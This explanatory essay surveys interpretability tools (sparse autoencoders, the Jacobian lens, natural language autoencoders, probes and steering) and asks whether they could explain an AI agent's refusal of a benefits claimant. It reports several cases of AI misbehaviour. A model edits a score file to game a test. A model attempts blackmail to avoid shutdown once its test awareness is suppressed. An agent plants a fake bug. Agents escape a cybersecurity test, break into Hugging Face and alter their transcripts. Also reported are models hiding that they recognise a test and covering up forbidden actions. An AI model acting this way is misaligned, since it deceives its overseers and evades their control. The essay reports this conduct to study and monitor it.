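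Training the autoencoder takes a lot of computing power, and someone then has to name each feature, usually by reading the texts in which it is strongest. A name that fits those texts may not fit the feature's role in Pruitt's file.

Researchers can also trace how features affect one another and draw the result as an attribution graph, which estimates how much each earlier feature contributed to a particular output. This comes closest to what Pruitt wants. A graph of her refusal might show that a feature for repeated payments made the agent more likely to treat the money as income, while a feature for family loans was absent. But the graph describes an approximation of the model, so an expert would need to test it by editing those features in the model.

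### Putting activations into words

The newest tools turn activations directly into text. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, starts by asking how a small change in one layer would affect the model's last layer, either at the same word or at any later word in the text. It averages the answer over a thousand texts:

J = average of (∂h_last ÷ ∂h)

The result is a table of numbers for each layer. Multiplying a list of activations by its layer's table and then by the weights the model uses to choose its next word gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activations make the model more likely to write, now or later. The calculation takes little compute, and a person needs no training to read the output.

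In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens listed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. In another case, the model read search results that the testers had invented, and the lens listed "fake" and "injection", although the model's reply mentioned neither suspicion.

One experiment is relevant to whether good test results can show that a system is safe. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the model's internal patterns for about thirty words such as "fake" and "fictional". It wrote that the scenario was a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in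 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, often giving the reason that blackmail is wrong. Removing those patterns probably also made it harder for the model to write the words, so the change in its written reasoning may have caused some of the effect.

The lens lists only single words or pieces of words and doesn't show how they fit together. If it listed "brother", "loan" and "Joan" for Pruitt's bank statement, an expert still couldn't tell who had lent money to whom. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and well-practiced behavior may not appear at all. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens, which reduces some of the noise by discarding activations that give poor readings.

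A natural language autoencoder can describe an activation in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how to build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns the activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is accurate. The descriptions helped the researchers find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized that it was being tested but had not written this down.

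This training does not directly reward true descriptions. A sentence about Pruitt could be right that the activation concerns money from a relative but include the made-up detail that the relative sends it every month. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. An agency that relied on the sentence alone would have the same problem it had with the log.

### Looking for moral concepts

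Several groups have used these tools to study moral judgment. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to find out whether models have organized moral concepts or only imitate moral language. It used a theory from psychology that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

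To find a direction for fairness, they gave each model short scenarios about fairness and others about different concerns, then subtracted the average activations:

v = average for fairness scenarios − average for the comparison scenarios

They also compared moral scenarios with ones that only break a social convention, so that the direction would not just represent unusual behavior. Then they took Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern, withheld the labels from the models, and measured how far each post's activations pointed in each direction. The resulting pattern resembled the human labels. It was already present in models trained only to predict text, and later chatbot training changed parts of it.

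Yu and colleagues also split the activations into features and found some with clear links to particular moral concerns. When they added a moral direction to a model's activations, its answers shifted in the expected way:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the size of the push. The results are good evidence that the directions affect what the models say about morality. They are weaker evidence for Yu and colleagues' suggestion that morality naturally divides into these five concerns, because the researchers built the directions from scenarios already sorted into five groups.

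An auditor could measure Pruitt's claim along the fairness direction. A high score would suggest that the model's activations resembled those it has when it reads about unfairness. To conclude that this affected the refusal, the auditor would have to remove the direction, run the claim again many times, and find that the agent approved it more often. Even that result wouldn't show that the agent had weighed fairness correctly, or that it had applied the program's rule about loans.

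*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) studied how models move between ethical theories while they reason. Models worked through 1,200 scenarios in four written steps. Another language model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five theories, including ones based on duty, consequences and virtue. In GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, the theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time. About one chain of reasoning in six kept the same leading theory throughout.

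These changes are smaller than they sound, because the leading theory often got only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift could put another theory ahead. Mixing theories also seemed to improve accuracy. In a separate test on six OpenAI models, accuracy averaged 60.8% when the models reasoned in steps and chose their own theories, and 53.4% when the researchers limited them to one.

Huang and colleagues then trained probes to predict the mix of theories in each step from the activations. The probes worked best at layer 63 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen, out of 81 in each. By a standard measure of the distance between two mixes, their error was 17% to 22% lower than that of a guess based only on the step's position, which is a modest improvement.

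The researchers also pushed the activations toward more consistent reasoning. This strengthened the link between consistency and accuracy in Qwen but removed it in Llama. They estimated that such changes could reduce switching by at most 7% to 9%. An auditor with these probes could say that Pruitt's agent had activations typical of reasoning about duty at a certain step. She would be predicting what kind of text the agent wrote there, and she still wouldn't know whether that text was connected to the decision.

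Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens includes a moral experiment with clearer evidence of cause. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection on principles such as honesty whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for one. They then gave it 27 records in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one, and asked it to report on progress, without interrupting it for a reflection. On a scale from 0 (a full admission) to 1 (presenting the fake bug as real), its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 afterward.

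The lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more often in the trained model's activations. When the researchers removed the patterns for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25. The new patterns therefore accounted for most of the improvement. In a second test, on role-played professionals with secret instructions to deceive, removing such patterns undid only part of the gain. An auditor could check a single report by removing the patterns and seeing whether the model became less honest, but she would be relying on the researchers' choice of words.

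### Editing out race and sex

A deployer may care more about removing a bias than understanding it. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tried to remove bias from models' hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Telling a model not to discriminate worked in simple tests but often failed once they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then favored Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points. The models could also infer an applicant's race from details such as her college, and their written reasoning didn't reveal that they had done so.

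Karvonen and Marks used a simple set of artificial examples to find directions for race and sex in the activations of several open models. They then set the activations along those directions to a fixed neutral value while the model processed each application. The gaps usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5, and the models did about as well as before on other tasks.

This result is useful to an agency because the agency can check the outcome with paired applications, without trusting anyone's interpretation of the numbers. For one rejected applicant, the employer could run her file many times with and without the edit. If the edit usually turned rejection into acceptance, she would have good evidence that something linked to race or sex had counted against her. The test would not show whether her religion or age had counted against her, because those would need separate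 directions.

### Less ambitious aims

For years, the most ambitious researchers wanted to take a whole network apart and explain what every piece does. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they now choose practical safety problems where their skills give them an advantage, and measure their progress by experiment. Henry quotes their judgment in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

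Anthropic's team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work, but over the past year has turned toward research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to monitor its deployed models, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

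Readings of a model's internal workings can be useful for monitoring even with an error rate that would be unacceptable in court. If a monitor flags 100 conversations and 90 turn out to be harmless, a reviewer has wasted some time but found ten real problems. A judge who wants to know why an agent refused one claimant has only a single reading, so there is no way to average out the errors.

### False discoveries

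Sceptics doubt that many published explanations are true. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested so many points in the scan that some seemed to respond by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. They point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even tests of cause and effect can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

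An expert who checked thousands of features for a link with refusals like Pruitt's would also find some by chance, and one of them might be labeled "single mothers" and appear to show discrimination. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against other explanations that might fit equally well. An expert could begin by running the same analysis on an untrained network. She should discard both explanations if the one from the untrained network is equally convincing.

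This criticism weakens some findings more than others. Before replacing "spider" with "ant", the researchers could predict that the answer should change to 6. A random network can't answer the question, so it can't pass that test. Most moral judgments have no such definite answer to predict, which makes research on them easier to get wrong.

### The case that networks are readable after all

Some researchers think the leading laboratories gave up on full understanding too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the evidence for superposition in early image models came mostly from weak tools and fixable faults in the models' design. He and his colleagues had found almost no units they could interpret in the last layer of one famous model. He says that 99% to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret in later models of the same size, trained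 on the same data but with better designs. He believes researchers can now understand most units in language models too.

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others support this with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They find that only a small share of a language model's units matter for any one word, and that people can describe those units briefly and predict when they will respond. In the model they tested, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 units and switching off the rest made its predictions only 2.9% worse.

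Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached partly similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a unit adds to the model's output. They describe a unit in a Llama model that contributes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Someone who looked only at what activates this unit would see two unrelated subjects, but the unit adds the same name in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

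The measurements look less encouraging in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of units needed was about twenty times as high in the largest model as in the smallest, because the largest has so many more units.

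Both sides could be right, because every unit might have a clear description and a decision could still depend on hundreds of thousands of them. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a single fact usually requires changing many units, even though those units mostly concern related subjects. An expert who could name every unit that responded to Pruitt's bank statement would still have to work out how they combined. AI agents could do much of that work, and Cammarata expects them to speed up such research, but the expert would then need a way to check the agents' account.

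Individual units are already useful for simpler jobs. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected units detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than programs trained on labeled examples. Units also helped an auditor find behavior that researchers had hidden in a model.

### Who can record the activations

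Nearly all the work on the strongest models comes from the companies that built them. Huang and colleagues could study GPT-5's written reasoning, but they could run their probes only on Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Most courts and agencies that rent a model also can't use any of these tools on it without the developer's help.

Even investigators on a developer's premises may be unable to examine a model's internal workings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry notes that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and that the agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR's 91-page report does not contain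 the word "activation". METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

At two bytes per number, the activations from Pruitt's claim would fill about 6.5 gigabytes, but nobody has to store them, because anyone with the exact version of the model and the exact text can recalculate them. An agency's purchase contract could therefore require the developer to keep each version for as long as claimants can appeal, and to run tests that an independent expert chooses. The expert would still have to trust that the developer had run the right model, because the developer would control the equipment.

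An open model would remove that dependence. Anthropic has published the code for its Jacobian lens, and researchers have released ready-made lenses and natural language autoencoders for several open models. An expert with a suitable computer could already use them to examine how such a model reads Pruitt's file. If she found that the pattern for "loan" was missing where the agent read the transfers, she could add it and see whether the agent then approved the claim. If the agency rents its model, she can only add a sentence about the loan to the file and run the claim again.
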